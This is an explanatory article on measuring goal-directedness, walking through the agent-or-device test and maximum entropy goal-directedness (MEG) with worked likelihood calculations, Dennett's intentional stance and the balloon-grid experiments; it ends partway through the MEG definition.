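# Measuring goal-directedness: the agent-or-device test and maximum entropy goal-directedness

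## What does it mean for a goal to predict behaviour?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as though it were pursuing a goal. People judge it informally when they say that a dog scratching at a door wants to go out, or that a falling stone has no goal. Two papers propose ways to measure it from a system's behaviour and a model of the world it acts in. The agent-or-device test, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), computes the probability that a goal explains the behaviour better than a direct rule from inputs to outputs does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), is a measure of how much better than uniform chance a goal predicts the system's actions. Both methods start from an idea in the philosophy of mind and build on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine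 learning that infers goals from behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues want to measure goal-directedness largely for safety reasons. They note that researchers have linked agentic AI systems to individual, systemic and catastrophic risks, and that some, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, have called for systems that are explicitly not agents. They hope an empirical measure would let companies and researchers track how goal-directed language models and other systems are, which matters for dangerous-capability evaluations and for governance. They acknowledge that someone could train a system to score high, but they think this adds little risk because a person with bad intentions can already train a system towards a harmful goal directly. Orseau and colleagues instead want a definition of agency that depends as little as possible on the human habit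 of seeing minds in things. They also suggest in passing that the measure could help in designing environments where agents thrive as agents.

### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott and colleagues explain their measure with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. If someone records the cheese's location and the mouse's direction over ten trials, the two will match in all ten for a mouse that always reaches the cheese.

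The record already describes the ten trials. Saying that the mouse wants the cheese adds a prediction about the eleventh, and about trials nobody has run, such as one where a wall blocks the shorter route. This claim is also much shorter than the record, and it stays short however many trials the observer adds. It can turn out to be wrong, since a mouse that wants the cheese should not keep walking away from it.

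In a world this small, the rival description "it moves towards the smell" predicts the same moves, so no number of trials will distinguish the two. A goal becomes more useful when many different movements, set off by different cues, have little in common except where they lead. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point about animals that seek food in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Such an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. Bennett thought it unbelievable that studying their physiology would show something common to all these behaviours that behaviours unrelated to food lack. Describing the behaviours as "seeking food" identifies what they have in common, and so allows predictions that the physiology would not make possible.

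### The intentional stance

Both measures are based on an idea of Dennett's, which he had defended since 1971 and set out in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) as a choice among strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will behave as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, they would predict that a mouse will go to the cheese because it can tell where the cheese is and mice like to eat.

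Dennett counts a system as a believer in the full sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Nobody has to find the beliefs inside its head first. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from particle physics. He argued that they would still miss something real, because countless different finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market. If predictive success is an objective fact, one can try to measure it.

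One worry about the intentional stance is that it fits everything. Dennett raised this himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as this one does. Dennett replied that this story adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

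That reply implies that a formula for goal-directedness must test whether the goal predicts behaviour better than some alternative, not just whether it predicts correctly. The two measures use different alternatives. Orseau and colleagues describe a system as an *agent* by the utility function it optimises, and compare this with describing it as a *device*, a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. The device description is their formal counterpart of the physical stance, and they leave the design stance aside. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with a policy that picks every action with equal probability, which is usually much easier to beat than a good mechanical rule.

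Orseau and colleagues compare agent and device descriptions in three cases taken from Dennett's writings or added in his spirit. Newtonian physics explains why the path of a thrown or falling stone is a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is better described as an agent, even when it runs without look-ahead search, because the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state, while the mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

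In Dennett's chess example, a player who takes the intentional stance towards an opponent can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, but can rarely tell which one the opponent will play. A goal usually predicts behaviour in this way, by making some actions more probable than others, so any score for how well it predicts has to be based on probabilities.

### Policies, utility functions and decision processes

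A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The mouse faces two situations, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, and has two actions in each. "Move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on" is a complete policy for the mouse.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome and stands for a hypothesised goal. Machine-learning papers often call the same object a reward function. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by how probable the policy makes it. For the mouse that goes the right way with probability 0.8 it comes to

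$$0.8 \times (+1) + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an expected utility of 1, one that tosses a coin has 0, and one that always goes away has −1. The policy with the highest expected utility is the *optimal* policy for that utility function. The utility function is part of the observer's hypothesis about the mouse, so the mouse doesn't have to represent these numbers itself.

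Most behaviour takes more than one step, and the standard model for it is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a utility function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the mouse, a state is the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Utilities add up over time, and many versions include a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a utility once for each step of delay.

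With a longer horizon, actions that bring no immediate reward can still have value. Suppose the cheese is two squares away, reaching it is worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9. If the mouse steps towards the cheese, it can arrive on the second move, so the step is worth 0.9. If it steps away, it can arrive only on the fourth move, so the step is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A mouse pursuing the cheese should therefore prefer to step towards it, even though neither step reaches it. A goal can predict every move along a path in this way. There is also a variant for systems that cannot see the full state. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that does not know where it is and can only smell which direction the cheese is in.

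### From behaviour back to a goal

Reinforcement learning starts with a utility function and looks for a policy that achieves high utility. In inverse reinforcement learning, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the problem in 1998, the task is to determine the utility function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which utility functions make a given policy optimal. Many usually do, so they added heuristics for choosing one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. One of their three algorithms needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all an observer of a real animal would have.

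Knowing an agent's goal can be more useful than copying its behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the utility function is generally the most succinct and transferable description of a task. A learner who knows the goal can compute a new policy when the environment changes. A learner who has only memorised "cheese on the left, go left" will fail if a wall blocks that route.

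Ramachandran and Amir also changed the form of the answer. Observed behaviour, they argued, seldom contains enough information to single out one utility function, so an algorithm should return a probability for each candidate. They use Bayes' rule, which for a candidate utility function $U$ reads

$$P(U \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{P(\text{actions} \mid U)\, P(U)}{P(\text{actions})}.$$

$P(U)$ is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to $U$ before watching. $P(\text{actions} \mid U)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed actions if $U$ were the goal. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of $U$ after watching, and the denominator makes the posteriors add up to one. To get the likelihood, they assume that an action's probability rises exponentially with its value under $U$, at a rate set by a parameter for how competent the observer takes the agent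 to be, so the agent may make mistakes. They tested this on simulated agents with known utility functions, in random decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states. The agents were deliberately somewhat short of optimal, and the Bayesian method's estimates were substantially closer to the true utility functions than those from Ng and Russell's method.

Those simulated agents all had goals, however, and the method explicitly assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its total utility. Suppose a mouse chooses its moves by tossing a coin, and the record shows equal numbers of moves towards the cheese and away from it. Given two candidate goals, reaching the cheese and avoiding it, the algorithm will assign each a probability of one half. An observer who had not watched the mouse would have started with the same probabilities, so the result does not show whether the mouse has one of these goals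 or neither.

Both measures are meant to fill this gap. Orseau and colleagues observe that earlier work could infer a person's intentions from their actions, but could not determine whether to treat a system as an agent in the first place. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish asking *which* goal a system is optimising from asking *to what extent* it can be seen as optimising one. Both measures add an explanation that involves no goal and compare the goal-based explanations with it. Orseau and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach, while MEG adapts a line of work that goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which applied the principle of maximum entropy to recovering a utility function from near-optimal behaviour.

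### Likelihoods, nats and a worked example

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese on eight trials out of ten and away on two. One hypothesis is that it pursues the cheese imperfectly and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The other is that it moves at random. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the product of the probabilities it gives to the ten observed moves. This is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² for the goal hypothesis and 0.5¹⁰ for the random one.

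| | Imperfect pursuit of the cheese | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the ten moves | 0.0067 | 0.00098 |
| Negative log-likelihood, in nats | 5.00 | 6.93 |
| The same, per move | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Posterior, from even priors | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Likelihoods shrink towards zero as a record grows, whichever hypothesis is right, so researchers report the more readable *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood. Lower is better, and zero means the hypothesis gave probability 1 to everything that happened. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per move. The unit is the *nat*, and a lead of one nat means that one hypothesis made the record about 2.72 times as probable as the other. Here the goal leads by 1.93 nats, a factor of about 6.9. For a mouse that follows the 0.8 policy, MacDermott and colleagues report the per-move figures with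 the opposite sign, as average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.69.

Bayes' rule combines the factor of 6.9 with the observer's prior to give a posterior. If the observer initially thought the two hypotheses equally probable, the goal hypothesis has a posterior probability of 6.9 / (6.9 + 1), or about 0.87. An observer who initially gave it a probability of 0.1 would raise that to about 0.43 on the same evidence.

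The strength of a tendency is different from the certainty that it exists. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese only 55% of the time, and a hypothesis predicts exactly that. The hypothesis gains an average of 0.005 nats per trial over chance, but over a thousand trials the gain comes to about 5 nats, or odds of roughly 150 to 1. Given enough trials, a posterior probability can therefore approach 1 even for a system with only a faint preference, whereas the average gain per move does not grow with the number of trials.

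The hypothesis that the system pursues the cheese perfectly does badly on the ten-trial record because it gives probability zero to any move away from the cheese. One such move makes its likelihood zero and its negative log-likelihood infinite. Dennett advised assuming perfect rationality at first and revising downwards as circumstances require, and both measures need a numerical version of that revision. Orseau and colleagues allow the system some probability of taking an action other than the best one, regardless of how much worse that action is. In MEG, worse mistakes are less probable.

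The choice of rival matters just as much. If the rival is a reflex, "move towards the smell with probability 0.8", instead of chance, the likelihoods become identical. The lead falls to zero nats, and the posterior stays equal to the prior however long the mouse runs. Orseau and colleagues therefore test their method in a larger grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible targets, where a rule that reacts to the square directly ahead and a plan to reach a particular balloon can produce different moves.

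## How does the agent-or-device test work, and what did it find?

The agent-or-device test starts from a record of what a system observed and what it did. An observer calculates how probable the actions would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these two likelihoods into a probability that the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective, because it depends on which devices and agents the observer considers and how plausible the observer found each one at the start.

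### One system, two descriptions

The same system can be both an agent and a device. Formally, a device is any function that takes the inputs and outputs so far and gives a probability for each possible next output, and an agent's policy is also such a function. The two descriptions differ in whether the observer states the system's reactions directly or has to calculate them from a utility function.

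The stone, the thermostat and AlphaGo's policy network can each be described as an agent or as a device. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Its two descriptions are similarly simple and predict the same behaviour, so an observer who starts undecided between them should stay roughly undecided.

AlphaGo's policy network is entirely reactive, mapping a board position to move probabilities. Its weights are a complete device description, but the goal of winning at Go is a better description. The test can therefore classify a system as an agent even if it does no planning when it acts.

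### The device mixture

An observer rarely knows which device a system would be, so the test uses a *mixture*, a weighted average of the probabilities that many candidate devices give to the recorded actions:

$$M_d = \sum_{d} w_d \, P(\text{actions} \mid \text{inputs}, d).$$

Here $w_d$ is the observer's prior for device $d$, and the weights add up to 1. The sum is never smaller than any one of its terms, so the mixture's negative log-likelihood can exceed that of the best candidate by at most $\ln(1/w_d)$. With a hundred equally weighted candidates, the excess is at most 4.6 nats however long the record gets. A larger class can fit more kinds of behaviour, but each candidate has less weight, so the possible excess goes up. In this way the test penalises complicated descriptions without a separate rule.

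In principle the class could contain every computable rule, with more weight on shorter programs. For their experiments Orseau and colleagues use a much smaller class of rules that react to a *context*, the small part of the recent history that determines the response. The mouse from the previous section has two contexts, cheese on the left and cheese on the right. A device of this kind has a fixed probability for each action in each context. The observer treats every way of dividing the probability among the actions as equally likely beforehand, and averages over all of them. The average has an exact formula that needs only counts:

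$$M_d = \prod_{c} \frac{(A-1)! \, \prod_{i} T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + A - 1)!}$$

$A$ is the number of available actions, $T_c$ is the number of times the system was in context $c$, and $T_{c,i}$ is the number of times it took action $i$ there.

The formula is easier to follow one action at a time. It gives the same result as predicting each action with probability

$$\frac{\text{times the system has taken this action in this context} + 1}{\text{times it has been in this context} + A}.$$

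With four actions, each action has probability 1/4 on the first visit to a context. If the system takes the same action on every visit, its probability rises to 2/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on towards 1. A reliable reflex soon becomes easy to predict, but the counts start from zero in each new context.

### The agent mixture

The agent calculation begins with a utility function $u$ and a model of the environment. The value of an action is the utility it is expected to bring at once plus the discounted value of what can follow:

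$$V_u(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} V_u(s',a')\,\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the general version of the test, a situation can be the system's whole history and the environment model can be uncertain, so an agent can learn about its surroundings as it acts. The best actions in a situation are those with the highest value, and several may tie.

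Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent follows an ε-greedy policy. With probability 1 − ε it picks uniformly at random among the best actions, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random among the others. In the usual reinforcement learning definition, the random choice can also land on a best action. They excluded best actions from the random choice so that they could average over ε exactly.

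Suppose the record has $T$ steps and the system took a best action on $m$ of them. Let $b_t$ be the number of best actions available at step $t$. For a known ε, the likelihood of the record is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{m}\,\varepsilon^{\,T-m} \prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{b_t} \prod_{\text{other}} \frac{1}{A-b_t}.$$

The first product runs over the steps where the system took a best action, and the second over the rest. Only the part in front depends on ε. The observer does not know ε, so the test gives every value from 0 to 1 the same prior density and averages over them. The average is a standard integral, the Beta function:

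$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{m}\,\varepsilon^{\,T-m}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{m!\,(T-m)!}{(T+1)!} = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}}.$$

The likelihood of the record under the utility function $u$ is then

$$P(\text{actions} \mid u) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}} \prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{b_t} \prod_{\text{other}} \frac{1}{A-b_t}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{T}{m}$ counts the ways to place the $m$ mistakes among the $T$ steps. It equals 1 when there are no mistakes, so in that case not fixing ε in advance adds only $\ln(T+1)$ to the negative log-likelihood, or 4.6 nats for 100 steps. The coefficient is largest when the system takes a best action half the time.

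It also equals 1 when the system never takes a best action. Because ε can be anything up to 1, consistent failure can raise the likelihood as well as consistent success. Under the goal of reaching the cheese, a mouse with two possible moves gets the same likelihood whether it always walks towards the cheese or always walks away. With four possible moves the effect is weaker, because the three wrong moves share the probability, but it does not disappear.

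The model also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. This matters little in a grid, where any wrong step wastes one or two moves, but it would matter a great deal in chess. An average player often misses the best move by a small margin but seldom gives away a queen for nothing, whereas an ε-greedy player's chance of making either mistake would not depend on how bad it was.

The last step averages over goals, just as the device mixture averages over devices:

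$$M_g = \sum_{u} w_u \, P(\text{actions} \mid u).$$

With four candidate goals of equal weight, leaving the choice of goal open adds at most $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats.

### From two likelihoods to a posterior

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each and assume that nothing else could have produced the record. The priors then cancel in Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L_d - L_g)}},$$

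where $L_d$ and $L_g$ are the negative log-likelihoods of the device and agent mixtures. Only the difference between them affects the result. A lead of 3 nats for the agent mixture gives a posterior of 0.95, and a lead of 7 nats gives 0.999. The same calculation yields a posterior for each individual goal, so the observer also learns which goal fits best.

The mouse example is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times, and the mouse goes toward it on four of the five trials in each case. If reaching the cheese is the only candidate goal, the agent likelihood is 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495, which is 6.20 nats. This is worse than the 5.00 nats for a hypothesis that fixed the success rate at 0.8 in advance, because the test has to allow for every other rate. The device likelihood is 1/30 for each context and 1/900 for both together,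 or 6.80 nats. The posterior probability of "agent" is about 0.65.

The agent mixture fits better because it uses one goal with one error rate for both contexts, while the device formula estimates the reaction to each context separately. If the mouse never made a mistake, the posterior probability that it is an agent would be 0.77 after ten trials and 0.96 after a hundred. The mouse looks like an agent here partly because the device class has no single rule "move towards the smell" with one error rate. Such a rule would fit the behaviour as well as the goal does.

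### A grid with four balloons

The experiments take place in a simulated grid with walls, corridors and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed positions. The system, shown as a yellow triangle, can move up, down, left or right at each step unless a wall is in the way.

For the agent mixture, the four candidate goals are the four balloons. Reaching the chosen balloon has a utility of 1 and everything else has 0. With discounting, the best moves from any square are those on a shortest route to the balloon. Orseau and colleagues compute these moves for every square and balloon before scoring a path.

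For the device mixture, a context consists of the system's last move and the kind of square directly ahead, which can be a wall, an empty square or a balloon of one of the four colours. This gives 24 contexts and nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Under one of these rules, the system goes straight unless there is a wall directly ahead, when it makes a quarter turn, so it moves along the walls. Reaction rules like this one are rather closer to Dennett's design stance than to his physical stance, although the paper presents devices as the counterpart of the physical stance.

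An agent's best moves depend on its position and the full map, but a device can react only to its last move and the next square. A long route around several walls is therefore much simpler to describe as pursuing a goal than as a set of reactions. The grid separates the agent and device descriptions much better than the mouse's two-way choice does, though this is partly because the devices don't have access to the map.

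Orseau and colleagues chose five of the six paths by hand to illustrate kinds of behaviour, and generated the sixth with random moves. Because no planning or reflex program produced the five chosen paths, the test's verdicts on them cannot be checked against a known mechanism. They can only be compared with what a person would think on seeing the path. The experiments included no human judges, but the paper suggests that a comparison with human judgements is worth investigating.

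The table gives negative log-likelihoods in nats. The chance column shows the values for a policy that picks each of the four moves with probability 1/4, which has a negative log-likelihood of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, per step. The chance column covers the three paths with a stated length.

| Path | Device | Agent | Chance | Verdict and posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 34.66 | device, 1.00 |
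| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | – | agent, 1.00 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.50 | agent, 1.00 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | – | device, 1.00 |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | – | agent, 1.00 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.63 | device, 0.92 |

### Circles and walls

Running in circles is the paper's prototype of device-like behaviour. A tight loop of four moves through open squares uses only four contexts, and the system always makes the same move in each. Over 25 steps it meets one context seven times and the other three six times each. The device formula gives a factor of 1/120 for the first and 1/84 for each of the others, which comes to 18.08 nats.

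The reported figure is 18.01, which looks like an error in the last digit. The paper also reports the negative logarithm of the agent's posterior as 19.40, which equals 37.48 − 18.08 exactly. The verdict is the same with either figure. The agent mixture does about 3 nats worse than chance on this path because a small loop repeatedly moves away from every balloon as well as towards it, so no balloon helps to predict the next move.

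The discrepancy is larger for wall-following. The two likelihoods differ by 25.46 nats, so the negative logarithm of the agent's posterior should also be about 25.46, but the reported value is 17.24, a gap too large for a small correction to explain. Even the smaller value puts the probability of "agent" below one in 30 million, so the test's answer is "device" whichever figure is wrong.

The meaning of the wall-following verdict is less clear. Orseau and colleagues remark that this path seems more agent-like than circles or random moves, and that an observer may be tempted to think the system wants to avoid walls. They argue that this impression fades once someone states the simple rule of turning when there is a wall ahead. They may be right, but the experiment did not compare that rule with a goal of avoiding walls, because the agent mixture contained only the four balloon goals. The 25-nat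 gap shows that a reaction rule predicts the path far better than a goal of reaching a balloon does. The gap might have been much smaller if the mixture had included a goal concerning the walls.

### Direct and roundabout routes

On the path that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture leads by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. Under the agent formula, its total of 11.31 nats could come from a flawless 19-step run with two equally good moves available on ten of the steps. The unknown goal would contribute 1.39 nats, the unknown ε 3.00 and the ten ties 6.93. Other combinations give the same total, including 39 steps with nine ties. In the 19-step case, more than half the total would come from ties, because knowing the goal does not help predict which of two equally short routes the system will take.

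The device mixture still does fairly well on this path, at 18.16 nats, and Orseau and colleagues note that a device description remains relatively simple. A system that mostly keeps moving in the same direction is easy to predict from its last move, whether or not it has a target.

The path to the blue balloon is much less efficient, taking 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. Each step away from the balloon adds two steps to the path, the wrong move itself and a later best action that makes up for it, so at least 15 of the moves must have been wrong. The agent mixture still leads by 11.49 nats, or odds of about 98,000 to 1. According to the paper, the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon compensates for the detours. Getting there takes many moves that depend on the layout of the whole grid, and a rule that reacts only to the square ahead predicts them poorly.

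The inefficient path therefore produces odds about a hundred times stronger than the direct one. The posterior would rank the two paths in the wrong order if it were read as a degree of goal-directedness, and when rounded it doesn't distinguish them, since both appear as 1.00. A long path to a remote target can supply a great deal of evidence for a goal even when the system wanders. Compared with chance, the goal improves the prediction of the inefficient path by only 0.29 nats per step, out of a possible 1.39.

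### Changing goals

In the fifth path, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The paper's text calls the first balloon magenta in one place and blue in another. Blue fits better with its account of the goal posteriors, in which the system seems to be heading for a balloon other than the magenta one between steps 3 and 19.

An agent mixture with fixed goals does badly on such a path, because every candidate goal makes a large part of it look like a series of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues wanted the test to allow for changes of mind, which people often attribute to others, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) observed in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They borrowed a technique from data compression called the *switching prior*, which averages over all possible sequences of goals. At step $t$ the system keeps its current goal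 with probability $t/(t+1)$ and otherwise draws again. For a given ε, the weight of each goal changes as follows:

$$w_{t+1}(u) = \frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{w_t(u)\,P(a_t \mid u)}{\sum_{v} w_t(v)\,P(a_t \mid v)} + \frac{1}{t+1}\,w_1(u).$$

The large fraction is the ordinary Bayesian update after the system takes action $a_t$. The last term gives a small share of the weight back to every goal, including goals that earlier moves had nearly ruled out. The weights of those goals can then recover quickly if the behaviour changes.

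The switching prior imposes only a small penalty when the goal never changes. The probability of keeping one goal throughout is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(T + 1) after T steps, a penalty of 4.6 nats over a hundred steps. Each change at step $t$ adds about $\ln(t+1) + \ln 4$ nats to the penalty, or 4.8 nats at step 30. A correctly predicted move gains at most 1.39 nats over chance, so a new goal at that point has to predict at least four moves almost perfectly to make up for the change. A system that picked a new balloon every three steps would gain nothing from the switching prior. This is why agents in the paper may change goals and still count as agents, provided that they do so rarely.

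Switching does not combine well with the exact average over ε, so Orseau and colleagues instead run a separate switching calculation for each of 50 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 1 and average the results. This takes 50 times as much computation as the version without switching, and they warn that the switching version's predictions may start to get worse after a few hundred steps. They report it only for this path because switching makes little difference to the others.

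Here the switching prior reverses the classification of the same path. With fixed goals, the negative log-likelihood is 92.14 nats for the agent mixture and 64.49 for the device, so the test would classify the system as a device with near certainty. With the switching prior, the agent mixture's figure falls to 30.30 nats, and the test would classify the system as an agent with almost as much certainty. An observer who assumes that goals never change can therefore mistake an agent that changes goals for a device.

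The posteriors over individual goals show how soon the test can recognise a target. While the system approaches its first balloon, the mixture gives little weight to magenta, most clearly from step 10, when the system enters a corridor, but does not yet distinguish among the other three. After the system turns back, the target is again uncertain until the system passes the entrance to the middle corridor, when green becomes clearly the most probable target. Up to that point, several balloons lie along the same route, so even a perfectly rational system's movements would not show which one it was heading for.

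### Random moves and the missing third verdict

On the last path, the system chose each of its 100 moves uniformly at random. Orseau and colleagues observe that neither description explains such behaviour well. The device and agent mixtures both fit the path worse than a uniformly random policy, which has no goal and reacts to nothing. The negative log-likelihood is 138.63 nats for the random policy, 141.64 for the device mixture and 144.11 for the agent mixture. The test still gives "device" a posterior probability of 0.92.

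The two mixtures do worse than chance for different reasons. The device class includes the correct rule, which gives every move a probability of 1/4 in every context, but the mixture also includes all the other rules and has to estimate the probabilities separately in each of the eight contexts that occurred. The agent class does not contain uniform behaviour in this grid, because the ε that makes all four moves equally likely depends on the square. It is 0.75 on a square with one best move and 0.5 on a square with two. The best-fitting value was around 0.6.

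Luck accounts for much of the device's lead. In the paper's table of contexts, the system faced a wall after an upward move four times and happened to move right each time. The device formula treats this as the beginning of a reflex, so it gives the four moves a total negative log-probability of 3.56 nats, compared with 5.55 at chance. This coincidence contributes 1.99 nats of the device mixture's 2.47-nat lead over the agent mixture.

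A longer random record would strengthen the verdict, with the probability that the system is a device approaching 1. The penalty for estimating the device's probabilities grows only logarithmically with the length of the record. The agent mixture, however, loses a roughly constant amount of log-probability relative to the device at each step, because no ε reproduces uniform behaviour.

That result is correct if "device" means only "not an agent", since a system that moves at random has no goal and a rule with equal probabilities is a legitimate input-output rule. But the word then covers both systems with reliable reflexes and systems with no pattern at all, and the posterior for the circles does not distinguish between them. An observer has to compare the negative log-likelihoods with chance to tell whether a verdict rests on a good explanation or on the better of two poor ones.

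Adding chance as a third hypothesis would be an easy way to fill this gap. With equal priors on all three, the posteriors for the random path would be about 0.95 for chance, 0.05 for "device" and less than 0.01 for "agent". For the circles and the roundabout route, chance would have a posterior near zero, and the original verdicts would not change.

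## How does MEG score behaviour against a known goal?

MEG compares a goal's predictions only with those of uniform chance. The observer works out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, finds the level that best predicts the system's actions, and subtracts the score of uniform chance on the same actions from that level's score. A goal does not determine which mistakes an imperfect system makes, so the observer also needs a model of those mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assumed an ε-greedy policy. MacDermott and colleagues instead derive their model from the principle of maximum entropy, a general rule for choosing a probability distribution when the known facts allow many.

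### The principle of maximum entropy

The *entropy* of a policy is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actions it takes. A policy that chooses between two moves by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that always makes the same move in a given situation has an entropy of 0. The maximum entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957, is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes this as "the least committed" distribution.

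Suppose an observer knows only that the mouse's expected utility is 0.6, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse must then succeed on 80% of trials, but it could do so in many ways. It might go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side the cheese is on, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Or it might always succeed when the cheese is on the left and only 60% of the time when it is on the right, which gives 0.34 nats. The observer has no reason to think the mouse does better on the left, and the maximum entropy policy treats both sides alike.

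This choice also limits how bad the prediction can be if the observer is wrong about the mouse's policy. Predicting 0.8 on both sides gives an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50 nats per move whichever of the two policies the mouse follows. Predicting the lopsided policy gives 0.34 if the mouse follows it, but an infinite value if the mouse follows the even policy and ever misses cheese on the left. Ziebart and colleagues prove more generally that, for sequences of actions, the maximum entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case negative log-likelihood of any prediction.

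### Causal entropy

When a system acts repeatedly, the observer has to decide what each action's probability may depend on. Ziebart and colleagues point out that in a world with chance events, a system does not know a future state until it has chosen the actions that come before it. Earlier methods for modelling one sequence given another assumed that all the states were known from the start. That assumption would wrongly give even a coin-tossing mouse an entropy of zero, because where the cheese was and whether the mouse got it reveal which way the mouse went.

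*Causal entropy* conditions each action only on what the system knows when it acts:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Causal entropy also leaves out the randomness of the world. For example, a mouse might choose between two tunnels, one that always leads to the same chamber and one that leads to either of two chambers with equal probability. Maximising the entropy of the whole path, chambers included, gives the unpredictable tunnel a probability of 2/3, because that tunnel adds ln 2 nats of entropy. Maximising causal entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra amount "bonus entropy". Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that including it creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

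MacDermott and colleagues took the framework from Ziebart's (2010) thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, which applies it to decision theory, game theory and control. Researchers still use it to infer utility functions. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) does so for games among very large populations.

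### One policy for each level of competence

MacDermott and colleagues want to allow for goal-directed systems that are not optimal, so they consider every expected utility that some policy could attain. For the mouse, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1. For each attainable value $u$, they take the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected utility is exactly $u$. These policies form the *maximum entropy policy set*, written $\Pi_U$ here. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) had already used maximum causal entropy policies to score how well a task explains behaviour, but at a fixed level of competence. With the whole set, the observer doesn't have to guess how competent the system is.

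Definition 3.2 in the MEG paper scores a policy $\pi$ using the member of the set that predicts it best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{A}\right)\right].$$

The expectation is over the situations and actions that $\pi$ produces, the sum is over the decisions in one run, and $A$ is the number of available actions. The first logarithm is the log-probability of an action under the goal-based model, and the second is its log-probability if every available action were equally likely.

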